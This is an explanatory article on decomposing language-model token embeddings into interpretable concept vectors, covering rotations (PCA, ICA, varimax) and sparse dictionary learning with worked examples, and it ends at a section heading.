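# Decomposing token embeddings into interpretable concept vectors in language models

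## What does it mean to decompose a token embedding into concepts?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, such as short words, pieces of longer words, and punctuation marks. Because the model computes with numbers, it replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers, or vector, called the token embedding. Decomposing a token embedding means writing it as a sum of other vectors that each represent a concept a person can name, such as *animal* or *plural*, weighted by how much of each concept the embedding contains. Researchers attempt this because a person can learn almost nothing from the embedding's original numbers individually.

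### From tokens to vectors and back

The token embeddings form a table, the embedding matrix, with one row for every token in the vocabulary and one column for every dimension of the model. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, treats this matrix as the entry point of the network. Many vocabularies contain 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, according to *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025), and a row usually has more than a thousand coordinates. When a text contains the token *winter*, the model looks up the row for *winter* and passes it to a stack of layers. Older designs first add a vector for the token's position. Most current ones handle position inside the layers, so the row enters the stack unchanged.

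Each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. The value of that vector at a given depth is a hidden state, and it depends on the text so far. The token *bank* has one static vector, its row in the embedding matrix, but its hidden states are contextual vectors, which differ between a text about rivers and a text about loans.

At the far end stands the unembedding matrix, which again holds one vector per token. (Some models use a single matrix for both jobs.) The model takes the dot product of the final hidden state with every unembedding vector, that is, it multiplies the two coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The number that comes out for a token is its logit, and the softmax function turns all the logits into probabilities. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes λ(x) for the final hidden state after a text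 x and γ(y) for the unembedding vector of a token y, which gives

Pr(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(y′)), summed over all tokens y′.

If we divide this formula for token y₁ by the same formula for token y₂, the sum cancels and the ratio of the two probabilities is exp(λ(x) · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₂))). The model's predictions therefore depend only on the differences between unembedding vectors, so adding the same vector to all of them changes no prediction.

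Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, give two reasons for studying these two matrices rather than the layers between them. Each vector belongs to a token, which makes it easier to attach a meaning to a direction. The matrices also consist of weights, so any structure they contain is present for every input and affects every prediction.

Many papers use the word "embedding" for something other than a static row of the token embedding table. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis* calls λ(x) a "context embedding", and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) uses the same term for the last layer's output at the last token. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write emb(x) for hidden vectors generally. Peng, Kleinberg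 and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, work with embedding models, which return one vector for a whole text. Findings about these contextual vectors need not hold for the table's static rows.

### Why single coordinates are unreadable

If a token embedding is (3, 2) and the next layer applies the weights (1, 1) to it, the dot product is 5. Rotating both vectors by ninety degrees gives (−2, 3) and (−1, 1). Their dot product is still 5, although the embedding's first coordinate has changed from 3 to −2. Any later computation that uses the embedding only through this dot product is therefore the same whichever version the model stores.

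Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT*, a paper on shrinking models, that the same holds for a whole transformer, the standard architecture of language models. Suppose Q is any orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation, possibly with a reflection. If we apply Q to the embedding matrix and every matrix whose output goes into the residual stream, and the inverse of Q to every matrix that takes its input from the stream, including the output matrix, the network's outputs stay exactly the same. The model also divides each vector by its length between layers, but Q doesn't change lengths, so applying it before or after this step gives the same result.

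The proof covers models that normalise by length only (RMSNorm). The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Ashkboos and colleagues handle this by folding the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices. A plain word embedding with no normalisation after it allows even more transformations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observe that applying any invertible matrix M to the embeddings and M⁻¹ to the weights that follow gives an identical model. M can stretch and shear the space, so it can change angles as well as coordinates.

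The training objective depends only on the model's outputs, so it doesn't favor storing a concept such as *plural* in a single coordinate over spreading it across all of them when both produce equally good outputs.

In practice, training is not quite neutral between axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, rotated a trained model of 200 million parameters and found almost no change in its loss, as the theory predicts. Yet in a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took extreme values, which should not happen if the axes were arbitrary. After ruling out normalisation and rounding error, they suspected Adam, the usual optimiser, because it rescales each weight's update separately. The post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains that rotating the parameters, training, and rotating back gives the same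 model as training without rotation under plain gradient descent, but a different model under Adam.

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) report evidence that individual axes carry a little readable meaning. In 12 models, they found the single coordinate that correlated best with each linguistic feature, then repeated the search after random rotations. The correlation was higher on the original axes by 0.054 for human ratings of how strongly words evoke the senses, and by 0.032 for ratings of emotional tone. The best rotation they could find beat the original axes on every target in all 12 models, by a much larger margin. They left the embedding layer out of their averages, so the result applies to token embeddings only by analogy.

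Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, are more optimistic about raw coordinates, and they examined the embedding matrix itself. For each of 175 concepts, they took 50 example tokens and found the coordinates whose sign (plus or minus) set those tokens apart from the rest of the vocabulary. They then scored every token by how many of the expected signs it had. In Gemma 3-4B, the score separated the examples from the other tokens almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9996 (0.5 is chance). Their baseline was random sets of tokens, and the comparison shows that related tokens share signs. But vectors that point in similar directions also share signs in any rotated copy of the space, so this is weak evidence that the original axes are special. Detecting a concept this way also takes dozens of coordinates together.

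### The weighted sum

If the given axes are no use, one can look for other vectors. A decomposition writes the token embedding x as

x = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_m d_m + e.

The dᵢ are the concept vectors, usually scaled to length 1. The cᵢ are their coefficients, and e is the reconstruction error, the part of x that the sum does not reproduce. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) use the same formula, plus a constant vector, for the activations inside a one-layer model. They note that it is an ordinary matrix factorisation, long familiar from dictionary learning.

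In a space of n dimensions, any n linearly independent vectors form a basis, and each embedding x has exactly one set of coefficients in that basis. The basis is orthogonal if its vectors are at right angles to one another. More than n vectors that span the space form an overcomplete dictionary, whose members are called atoms, and x then has infinitely many possible sets of coefficients. A set with only a few nonzero coefficients is called a sparse code.

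A two-dimensional example shows the differences. Let x = (3, 2) be the embedding of *wolf*, and suppose that a = (1, 0) stands for *animal* and c = (0, 1) for *dangerous*. These are orthogonal unit vectors, so the dot products of x with them, 3 and 2, are also the coefficients, and x = 3a + 2c. If we replace c with b = (0.6, 0.8), a vector for *predator* that lies between a and c, the dot product of x with b is 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4. But 3a + 3.4b is (5.04, 2.72), which overshoots x. The coefficients that rebuild x are 1.5 and 2.5, since 1.5 × (1, 0) + 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 2).

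| Concept vectors | Dot products with x | Coefficients that rebuild x | Sum of absolute coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| *animal* (a), *dangerous* (c) | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 | 5 |
| *animal* (a), *predator* (b) | 3 and 3.4 | 1.5 and 2.5 | 4 |

The dot products are larger than the coefficients because a and b overlap. The dot product of a and b is 0.6, so the 3.4 for *predator* is its coefficient of 2.5 plus 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 from *animal*.

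With all three atoms available, both codes rebuild x exactly, and so does every mixture of the two, such as 2.4a + b + 1.2c. Choosing one code requires a rule. Counting nonzero coefficients does not separate the two original codes, because each has two. A common rule is the L1 penalty, which selects the exact code with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. Here that is the code using *animal* and *predator*, whose sum is 4, compared with 5 for the other original code. If only one atom is allowed, the best choice is *predator* with a coefficient of 3.4, which leaves an error of length 1.2.

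### What a coefficient measures

The coefficient of *animal* in *wolf* is 3 in one code and 1.5 in the other, even though only the other concept vector in the set changed. In an orthogonal basis, each coefficient depends only on the embedding x and its own concept vector. Otherwise, it measures what the concept contributes to one particular reconstruction, which depends on the other vectors in the dictionary and the rule used to choose the code. The coefficient also depends on scale, so doubling the length of a concept vector halves its coefficient.

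A dot product with a concept's direction differs from the coefficient because it measures how far x points in that direction, counting any overlap with other concepts. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the two quantities by giving each concept two vectors. The representation vector goes into the sum, and the probe vector's dot product with x gives the coefficient. For *animal* and *predator*, the probes are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), and their dot products with (3, 2) are 1.5 and 2.5. Each probe is orthogonal to the other concept's representation vector, though the two representation vectors are not orthogonal to each other.

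Overlap of this kind also affects what the model associates with a word. When Kozlowski and colleagues moved the embedding of *winter* towards *beautiful*, the model also associated winter more with *kind*. Across the qualities they tested, such side effects grew with the cosine between the two directions.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) stress in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that cosines and orthogonality depend on the choice of inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors into a number. If we shear the plane so that a moves to (1, 0) and b to (0, 1), x moves to (1.5, 2.5). Its coefficients stay the same, but they now equal its dot products with a and b. One much-discussed choice, the causal inner product, makes concepts orthogonal if they can vary independently of each other.

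A small reconstruction error does not show that the vectors are concepts, because any n linearly independent vectors, even random ones, can reconstruct every n-dimensional embedding exactly. Bricken and colleagues also ask that a person be able to describe when a component is active and how changing it affects later computation, and that the components together account for a good share of what the decomposed part of the model does.

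Sparsity narrows the set of possible dictionaries. Without it, as Yao and colleagues note, one can mix the atoms with any invertible matrix, undo the mixing in the coefficients, and get the same reconstruction. A penalty on each coefficient reduces that freedom to reordering the atoms and flipping their signs. Peng and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised case, in which every vector is an exact sum of at most K out of M well-separated atoms and the data cover every combination of K atoms richly enough. A smaller dictionary that still reconstructs every vector must then use at least twice as many atoms for some of them. This result is only suggestive for token embeddings, because the richness condition requires infinitely many different vectors once K exceeds 1, and a vocabulary is finite.

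### The hypothesis behind it

This decomposition assumes that concepts are directions, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. The classic illustration comes from word embeddings, where *king* − *man* + *woman* lands near *queen*. Superposition is the idea that a model holds more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually orthogonal vectors, but Elhage and colleagues note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the number of almost orthogonal vectors grows exponentially with n. Because these vectors are not exactly orthogonal, each concept registers slightly on the others. This interference stays low as long as few concepts are active at once. According to Garg and colleagues, if at most k of m concepts are active, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to read off each concept with a dot product. If superposition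 holds for token embeddings, no basis can give every concept its own vector, which is the argument for using overcomplete dictionaries, which have more vectors than dimensions.

Lee and colleagues distinguish the weak form of the hypothesis, that some concepts are directions, from the strong form, that all are. The weak form has many supporting examples, but the strong form has known exceptions, such as models that place the days of the week on a circle. Analogy results are also inconsistent. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, an older set of word embeddings, reached 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one. They conclude that the claim can only be tested for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset. That seems right, and it means that evidence from the middle layers is not enough to establish whether the hypothesis holds for the embedding matrix.

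### Where the methods differ

The concept vectors may come from the embeddings themselves, through a rotation of the axes or a dictionary fitted to the data. They may also be the vectors of ordinary words, or come from a resource made outside the model, such as a list of opposites or WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings from general to specific. If the concept vectors are independent, which is possible only with n or fewer, the coefficients are unique. A larger set needs a rule, such as the L1 penalty, to choose among the possible coefficients. Some methods compute coefficients as dot products, others solve for the best reconstruction, and sparse autoencoders use a small trained network. As the *wolf* example shows, these methods can give different coefficients unless the vectors are orthogonal.

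Each concept vector then needs a label. For a learned dictionary, a person or another language model usually proposes one after looking at the tokens with the largest coefficients. Concepts taken from an outside resource already have labels, but someone still has to test whether each vector matches its label.

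## Can a rotation of the axes make embedding dimensions readable?

A rotation preserves all lengths and dot products, so researchers who want readable axes can try any rotation without losing information. They need a criterion for choosing among the infinitely many rotations. Most have worked with word embeddings such as GloVe, which come from small stand-alone models. They have only recently turned to the vocabularies of large language models.

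### Axes of greatest variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) first subtracts the average embedding from every row of the matrix. It then finds the direction along which the rows vary most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on until there are as many axes as dimensions. These axes are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. Because this matrix is symmetric, its eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are orthogonal.

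PCA does not consider meaning when it chooses axes. In the *wolf* example, the vectors for *animal* and *predator* are a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8). If their coefficients vary independently across the vocabulary, each with variance 1 (an unrealistic assumption), the principal axes point along a + b and a − b, with variances 1.6 and 0.4. A word can score high on the first axis because it is strongly *animal*, strongly *predator*, or moderately both, and the second axis measures *animal* minus *predator*. PCA cannot return the two concept vectors themselves, because they are not at right angles, as principal axes must be.

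The axes are also not unique when two directions have equal variance. The embeddings then vary equally in every direction of the plane those two span, so any two perpendicular axes in that plane are equally good. If the variances are only close, a small change in the data can rotate the axes by a large angle.

Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, trained two models on the Russian Wikipedia with the same settings and rotated each with a singular value decomposition, which amounts to PCA without the centring. He then compared the 50 words with the highest values and the 50 with the lowest on each axis across the two models. The first principal axes shared many words and appeared in almost the same order, whereas the original axes had far less in common. The later principal axes had nearly equal variances and did not match reliably. In the published Russian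 models he examined, several of the early principal axes were easy to interpret. They corresponded to function words, foreign words, surnames, grammatical cases and the vocabulary of Wikipedia's discussion pages.

Zobnin also proved that, on his own measure, rotation can only redistribute interpretability among the axes. An axis scores well if similar words have similar coordinates on it. The total score over all axes is the same for every rotation, so the first axes gain only what the others lose. But this result depends heavily on the measure. A principal axis's score is proportional to the square of its variance, so the measure favors high-variance axes whether or not anyone can tell what they represent.

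### Rotations from factor analysis

Psychologists have long had the same difficulty when they use factor analysis to summarise questionnaire answers in a few factors, because rotated factors fit the answers just as well. They usually pick the rotation in which each question depends mainly on one factor. In an example from *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability* (Park, Bak and Oh, 2017), a question about defining an engineering problem has weights of 0.759 and −0.389 on two factors before rotation, and 0.830 and 0.153 after it.

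They applied the same procedure to embeddings, with words in place of questions and dimensions in place of factors. Their criterion has two terms. For each word, the first term multiplies together the squares of each pair of its coordinates and adds up the products. This sum is zero only if the word has at most one nonzero coordinate. For each axis, the second term does the same with the coordinates of each pair of words. The rotation minimises a weighted sum of the two terms, and the standard variants, such as varimax and parsimax, differ only in the weighting.

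They tested the result with word intrusion, taking the five highest-scoring words on an axis and adding an intruder, a word from the lower half of that axis that ranks in the top tenth of another. The score is the average distance from the intruder to the five words, divided by the average distance among the five, so 1 means no coherence. They trained 300-dimensional vectors on the English Wikipedia with skip-gram, a method that learns word vectors by predicting neighbouring words. Rotating these vectors with parsimax raised the score from 1.258 to 1.596. For GloVe vectors, varimax gave the highest score, raising it from 1.095 to 1.289. The top words on one original skip-gram axis were *householder*, *asked*, *indicted*, *there* and *ethnic*, while those on one rotated axis were *twitter*, *facebook*, *youtube*, *myspace* and *internet*.

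Park and colleagues used these distances because they considered human judges impractical for so many axes. A high score therefore means that the top words lie close together in the embedding space, not necessarily that a person could name what they share. Park and colleagues also found that axes tend to be readable at only one end. With parsimax, the coherence of the highest-scoring words had a correlation of −0.73 with that of the lowest-scoring words.

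### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) does not require concept vectors to be orthogonal in the original space. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, describe the computation as an extension of PCA. ICA first centres the embeddings, then whitens them by expressing each one along the principal axes and dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation. The whitened embeddings have variance 1 in all directions, so variance no longer distinguishes one direction from another. ICA then rotates them until the coordinates are as far as possible from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). In symbols, S = XAR, where X holds the centred embeddings, A whitens them, R is the rotation and S holds the new coordinates.

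In the example above, whitening moves *animal* to (0.71, 0.71) and *predator* to (0.71, −0.71). These are at right angles, and a turn of 45 degrees gives each concept its own axis. Undoing the whitening stretches the plane unevenly and brings back the original vectors, whose cosine is 0.6. In general, then, ICA axes are orthogonal in the whitened space but not in the original one. (Whitening in effect replaces one inner product with another, as the causal inner product does.)

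Non-Gaussian coordinates are more likely to represent single concepts. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, so an axis that mixes several concepts should look more Gaussian than an axis for one of them. A common measure of non-Gaussianity is excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of a standardised coordinate, minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian and large when a few values are extreme. A concept that is fully present in one word out of a hundred and absent from the rest has an excess kurtosis of about 95, while an even mixture of two such independent concepts has half that.

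The same property helps a human reader, who usually interprets an axis by looking at the words with the most extreme values. If most words sit near zero and a few stand far out, those few define the axis. If the values follow a bell curve, there is no clear cut-off between the top words and the rest. Skewness also helps because it puts the extreme values on one side, so the reader needs one label instead of two. Yamagiwa and colleagues flip each axis so that its long tail is positive.

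They tried this on 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors and named each axis after its top word. *Ferrari* had large values on [cars] and [italian], *kurosawa* on [film] and [japanese], and *sushi* on [japanese] and [dishes]. In the word intrusion test, the ICA axes scored 1.57, against 1.26 for varimax and 1.13 for PCA. On whitened data, varimax is almost the same as maximising total kurtosis, which makes it a form of ICA too. The gap between the two scores must therefore come from the measure of non-Gaussianity or from the optimisation. The ICA program used log cosh, which grows much more slowly than the fourth power used in kurtosis and so gives extreme values less weight.

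Another test kept only each word's largest coordinates and set the others to zero. On analogies between countries and their capitals, one coordinate per word gave a score of 0.57 with ICA and 0.03 with PCA. Ten coordinates gave 0.90 and 0.37. All 300 gave 0.97 for both, and these scores had to match because the two methods differ only by a rotation. This is better evidence than the lists of top words because it tests the embeddings in use, and it shows that ICA concentrates much of a word's content in a few coordinates.

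### Do the same axes come back?

An axis that reflects something about language should turn up again in other embeddings, but the original coordinates hardly do. De Varda and colleagues matched each coordinate of one model's hidden states with its best counterpart in another model and found an average correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. The average was only 0.30 even for two models that differed only in their random seed.

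Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on word embeddings for English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, using 50,000 words per language. They used translation pairs to correlate every English axis with every axis in each of the other languages, and paired the axes greedily, starting with the highest correlation. The best-matched axes concerned first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants, and meals. Axes also matched between English word embeddings and contextual vectors from BERT, an older language model, and even between words and images. PCA axes matched much less well.

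Their translation test gives some idea of how much of the space is shared across languages. After matching the axes, they looked up the nearest foreign word for each English one. Averaged over five European languages, the top candidate was correct 19% of the time for ICA and 1% for PCA. A linear map fitted directly to translation pairs reached 85%. ICA's accuracy stayed at 19% when they randomly rotated and rescaled each language's space, because whitening removes such distortions. The 19% result is consistent with some axes corresponding well and many not, so I would not call the geometry universal.

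Greedy pairing can also produce false matches, because some of the 90,000 correlations will be high by chance. And ICA starts from a random rotation, so two runs on the same embeddings can end with different axes. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024) addressed both problems in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*. They ran ICA ten times each for English, Japanese and Chinese, and grouped each language's 3,000 axes into 300 clusters. They scored each cluster by how much more its axes correlated with one another than with axes outside it. Out of a maximum of 1, 118 clusters scored above 0.8 in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese. So in each language, well over half the axes did not recur reliably across runs on the same data.

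They then compared the best 118 axes from each language, using a significance test corrected for the number of comparisons. About a third of these axes (120 of 354) matched an axis in another language. The matched axes formed 47 groups, 26 of which covered all three languages. One group joins an English axis with the top words *boat*, *sail* and *buoy* to Japanese and Chinese axes about fishermen and whaling. Five people who knew all three languages judged whether matched axes were similar enough, and their agreement was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.364. Li and colleagues take this as support for the axes, but kappa measures how much the judges agreed with one another, not how often they accepted a match.

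### Testing whether there is anything to find

ICA returns axes for any data, including noise. If the embeddings were exactly Gaussian, they would look the same from every direction after whitening, so the choice of rotation would be arbitrary. With few vectors and many dimensions, ICA can still find directions that look non-Gaussian by chance. Yamagiwa and colleagues consider this unlikely for their 50,000 words in 300 dimensions.

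Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, statistically test the null hypothesis that the cloud of embeddings has no preferred directions. They first equalise the variances with a singular value decomposition, because an elongated cloud would otherwise appear structured. They then compute either the average absolute kurtosis along the axes or the best varimax score over all rotations. For comparison, they give every vector its own random rotation, which keeps its length but destroys any shared direction, and compute the statistic again. They repeat this many times to find what values to expect from a cloud without structure.

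They ran the test on image embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. Embeddings of ordinary photographs departed clearly from the null distribution on both statistics. Embeddings of pure white-noise images did not (p = 0.62 and 0.81), so the structure comes from the photographs, and CLIP does not impose it on every input. The test requires only a matrix of vectors, so it would work equally well on token embeddings, but the CLIP result does not show what it would find there. Rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that preferred directions exist, and a person may still be unable to name them. Zhao and colleagues prove that varimax recovers the true axes, up to order and sign, if the coefficients are independent and have heavier tails than a Gaussian.

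### The vocabularies of large language models

*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applies the method to the input embedding matrices of three language models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and the other two have roughly 250,000 each. GPT-2 and Gemma 2 use the same matrix at the output, so their axes also describe unembedding vectors. Liu and Han scale every row to length 1 before centring and whitening, so the axes describe an embedding's direction, not its length.

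In Qwen, *king* and *queen* both score high on an axis that the annotators labelled "Royal". *Queen* also scores high on "Woman, Female" and "Letter Q", and *king* on "Letter K" and an axis for common tokens. *Actor* and *actress* both score high on "Film, Movie", and *actress* also scores high on "Woman, Female". In GPT-2, the strongest axes for *bank* include "Bank, Mortgage", "A Room or Place", "Group, Team" and "Letter B". So a good part of what ICA finds in a token embedding is spelling. Liu and Han point out that *king* and *actor* have no male axis among their top components, an asymmetry that the formula *king* − *man* + *woman* does not show. But they list only the five strongest axes for each token, so a male axis could rank lower.

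The annotators also labelled 150 randomly chosen axes, 50 per model, and were highly confident about 127 of them. A second expert tested those 127 labels on new prompts, supporting 121 and partly supporting the other 6. The sample mixes axes from the embedding matrix with axes from all the later layers, so these figures are not a success rate for token embeddings. The audit covered only ICA axes, so it is unknown how many random or principal axes the same annotators would have labelled with equal confidence.

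Researchers are also starting to apply ICA to contextual vectors. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) reports that the top words on some ICA axes in text-embedding models reveal the language of a translation task.

The weighting of tokens deserves more attention than it has had. Liu and Han count every token once, so a rare word fragment influences the axes as much as *the*. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared several weightings for their skip-gram vectors and got the best results when they sampled words roughly in proportion to their frequency. The weighting could matter more for language models, because their vocabularies contain many rare fragments.

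### No more axes than dimensions

A full set of rotated axes can represent every embedding exactly, but only by using all the coordinates. When *ferrari* is described as [cars] plus [italian], those are the two prominent values among 300, and most of the others are small but not zero.

The number of axes cannot exceed the number of dimensions, which is 768 for GPT-2 Small. It may be lower, because ICA sometimes fails to settle on a stable solution for a full set of axes, and Liu and Han then halve the number and try again. If the embeddings represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, any rotation has to leave some concepts out or combine several on one axis.

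Whitening adds a second restriction, which more dimensions would not remove. It makes all coordinates uncorrelated, but many concepts are correlated. Suppose 10% of the words in a vocabulary name animals and 4% name mammals. Since every mammal is an animal, the two properties have a correlation of 0.61. ICA therefore cannot give both of them an axis whose coordinates only record which words have the property. At least one axis has to represent something harder to name, such as the part of *mammal* that *animal* does not predict. An overcomplete dictionary has neither restriction.

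## Can a sparse dictionary learned from embeddings recover concepts?

Dictionary learning uses only the embeddings to search for a set of vectors, called atoms, such that each embedding can be rebuilt from a few of them. Olshausen and Field used it in the 1990s to model how neurons represent natural images, according to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a paper on the internal features of a language model. Researchers have since applied it to word embeddings, then to the hidden states of transformers, and most recently to embedding matrices.

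### Finding atoms and codes together

Let xᵢ be the embedding of word i, aᵢ its code, and D the matrix whose columns are the atoms. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, look for the D and the codes that minimise

Σ ‖xᵢ − Daᵢ‖² + λ Σ ‖aᵢ‖₁ + τ‖D‖².

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, weighted by λ. The third term keeps the atoms short. Without it, doubling every atom and halving every coefficient would halve the L1 penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. Repeating this would shrink the penalty towards zero without making any code sparser. Other methods replace the L1 penalty with a cap on the number of nonzero coefficients per word, such as five.

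In the *wolf* example, the exact code used 1.5 of *animal* and 2.5 of *predator*. With λ = 1.6, the best code becomes 1 and 2. This introduces a squared error of 0.8 but lowers the penalty from 6.4 to 4.8, so the total falls from 6.4 to 5.6. At λ = 4.8, the coefficient of *animal* reaches zero, leaving only *predator* with a coefficient of 1. So the L1 penalty removes weak atoms, but it also shrinks the coefficients of the remaining atoms.

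Finding the best atoms and codes together is a non-convex problem, so a program can get stuck in a solution that is far from the best one but that small changes don't improve. With the L1 penalty, the problem becomes convex if either the atoms or the codes stay fixed, so the usual algorithm alternates between them. It starts from random atoms and finds the best code for each word separately. Then it holds the codes fixed and adjusts the atoms to reduce the total error. For example, if the words that use *predator* all have errors pointing in roughly the same direction, the *predator* atom moves that way. It repeats both steps until the total error hardly changes.

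A post by the Stanford AI Lab compares K-SVD, a well-known algorithm for learning sparse dictionaries, to k-means clustering. K-means assigns every point to one cluster centre and moves each centre to the average of its points. K-SVD works similarly, but a word can belong to several clusters, to a different degree in each.

Many of these methods also forbid negative coefficients. Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, justify this by how people describe things. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its large bridges, but not that it lacks the Statue of Liberty. The constraint also makes labelling easier, because each atom needs only one label. A rotated axis with a meaning at each end needs two atoms in the dictionary.

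Atoms can still cancel each other when their coefficients are non-negative. In *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) require non-negative coefficients but allow negative numbers inside the atoms, so two atoms that point in partly opposite directions can offset each other in the sum.

### Dictionaries for word embeddings

In 2012, Murphy and colleagues introduced non-negative sparse embeddings (NNSE). *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) explains that they factorised a matrix of word co-occurrence statistics, rather than existing embeddings, and used the resulting codes as embeddings.

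Faruqui and colleagues instead converted existing vectors, so their method works with any embedding. They turned 300-dimensional GloVe vectors into codes with 3,000 coefficients, 91% of them zero. Each word therefore has about 270 nonzero coefficients, almost as many as the original 300 coordinates and too many to read as a description of the word. The codes for a set of 50-dimensional vectors were much sparser, with about 10 of 500 coefficients nonzero. They chose the dictionary size and penalty by performance on a word similarity test, requiring at least 90% zeros, so they did not tune the codes for readability. The average score across seven other language tasks and four sets of vectors rose from 71.0 with the original vectors to 75.2 with the codes, which suggests that the codes kept the useful information.

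They measured readability with the word intrusion test, which other researchers had devised for topic models. They used human judges, whereas Park and colleagues later relied on distances. A judge sees a dimension's four top words and an intruder in random order, and has to pick out the intruder. For example, the intruder in *naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity* is *identity*. If the top words have something in common, the intruder should be easy to find. A judge who guesses at random would be right 20% of the time.

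Faruqui and colleagues asked three judges about the 25 highest-variance dimensions of each set of vectors. The judges' accuracy was 57% on the original dimensions and 71% on the sparse ones.

SPINE replaced the alternating algorithm with an autoencoder, a network that encodes its input and then tries to rebuild it. The network maps a 300-dimensional word vector to 1,000 hidden units, limits each unit to values between 0 and 1, and rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the units' output vectors, which act as atoms. One penalty applies when a unit's average value over all words exceeds 0.15. A unit with a value of 0.15 for every word would avoid this penalty, so a second penalty, z(1 − z), pushes each value z towards 0 or 1.

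Subramanian and colleagues tested 300 randomly chosen dimensions from each sparse representation, along with dimensions of the original vectors. Three crowd workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted.

| Dimensions | Intruders found, GloVe | Intruders found, word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 23% | 26% |
| Sparse coding, method of Faruqui and colleagues | 28% | 42% |
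| SPINE | 68% | 75% |

The original dimensions score barely better than guessing. Faruqui and colleagues' method does much worse here than in their own test, but the two tests are not comparable, because one used high-variance dimensions and the other a random sample. The version tested here also had 1,000 atoms instead of 3,000. SPINE had an advantage because Subramanian and colleagues had tuned it with an automatic measure of whether a dimension's top words belong together, which is the same property this test measures.

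SPINE's gain is so large that tuning does not obviously explain all of it. But the test shows judges only four of the words that activate each dimension. If all values were exactly 0 or 1, the 0.15 target would let a dimension be active for 2,250 of the 15,000 training words. The judges also have to guess what the dimension is about. In *Word Equations* (2020), judges were more accurate when they were given the dimension's name as a hint.

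With 2,000 or more units, SPINE's dimensions became more coherent, but the codes did much worse on language tasks. Subramanian and colleagues point out the extreme case, in which every word has its own dimension. Each dimension would be perfectly readable, but the codes would no longer capture any relationships between words.

Zhang and colleagues used the codes to examine individual words. They learned 1,000 atoms, which they call "word factors", from 300-dimensional vectors, sampling words by frequency. In GloVe, the largest factors of *apple* were technology, fruit, dessert and organism. *King* had a bedding factor as well as a royal one when the vectors came from a web crawl, but no bedding factor when they came from Wikipedia, which rarely mentions king-size beds. In fastText, which builds word vectors from fragments of spelling, *sing* scored unusually high on a present-tense factor,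 presumably because it ends in *ing*. Such findings are useful because they reveal quirks of the training data or method that could easily be missed in a list of nearest neighbours.

They also tested the factors by adding them, scaled to length 4, to word vectors with an average length of 7.2. *King* plus the female factor landed nearest to *queen*, and *hospital* plus the vehicle factor landed nearest to *ambulance*. On a standard analogy test, GloVe's accuracy rose from 72.7% to 78.0% when they required the answer to score higher on the relevant group of factors than the words on the other side of the analogy. For a question about gender, *queen* had to score higher on the female factors than the male words did. But this rule uses the question's type, which ordinary vector arithmetic does not use, so the improvement may not come from the factors alone.

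Zhang and colleagues named the factors themselves from lists of top words, and report that fewer than 10% of the factors had no meaning they could identify. They did not run an intrusion test, so this figure cannot be compared with SPINE's.

### Why an ambiguous word is a sum of its senses

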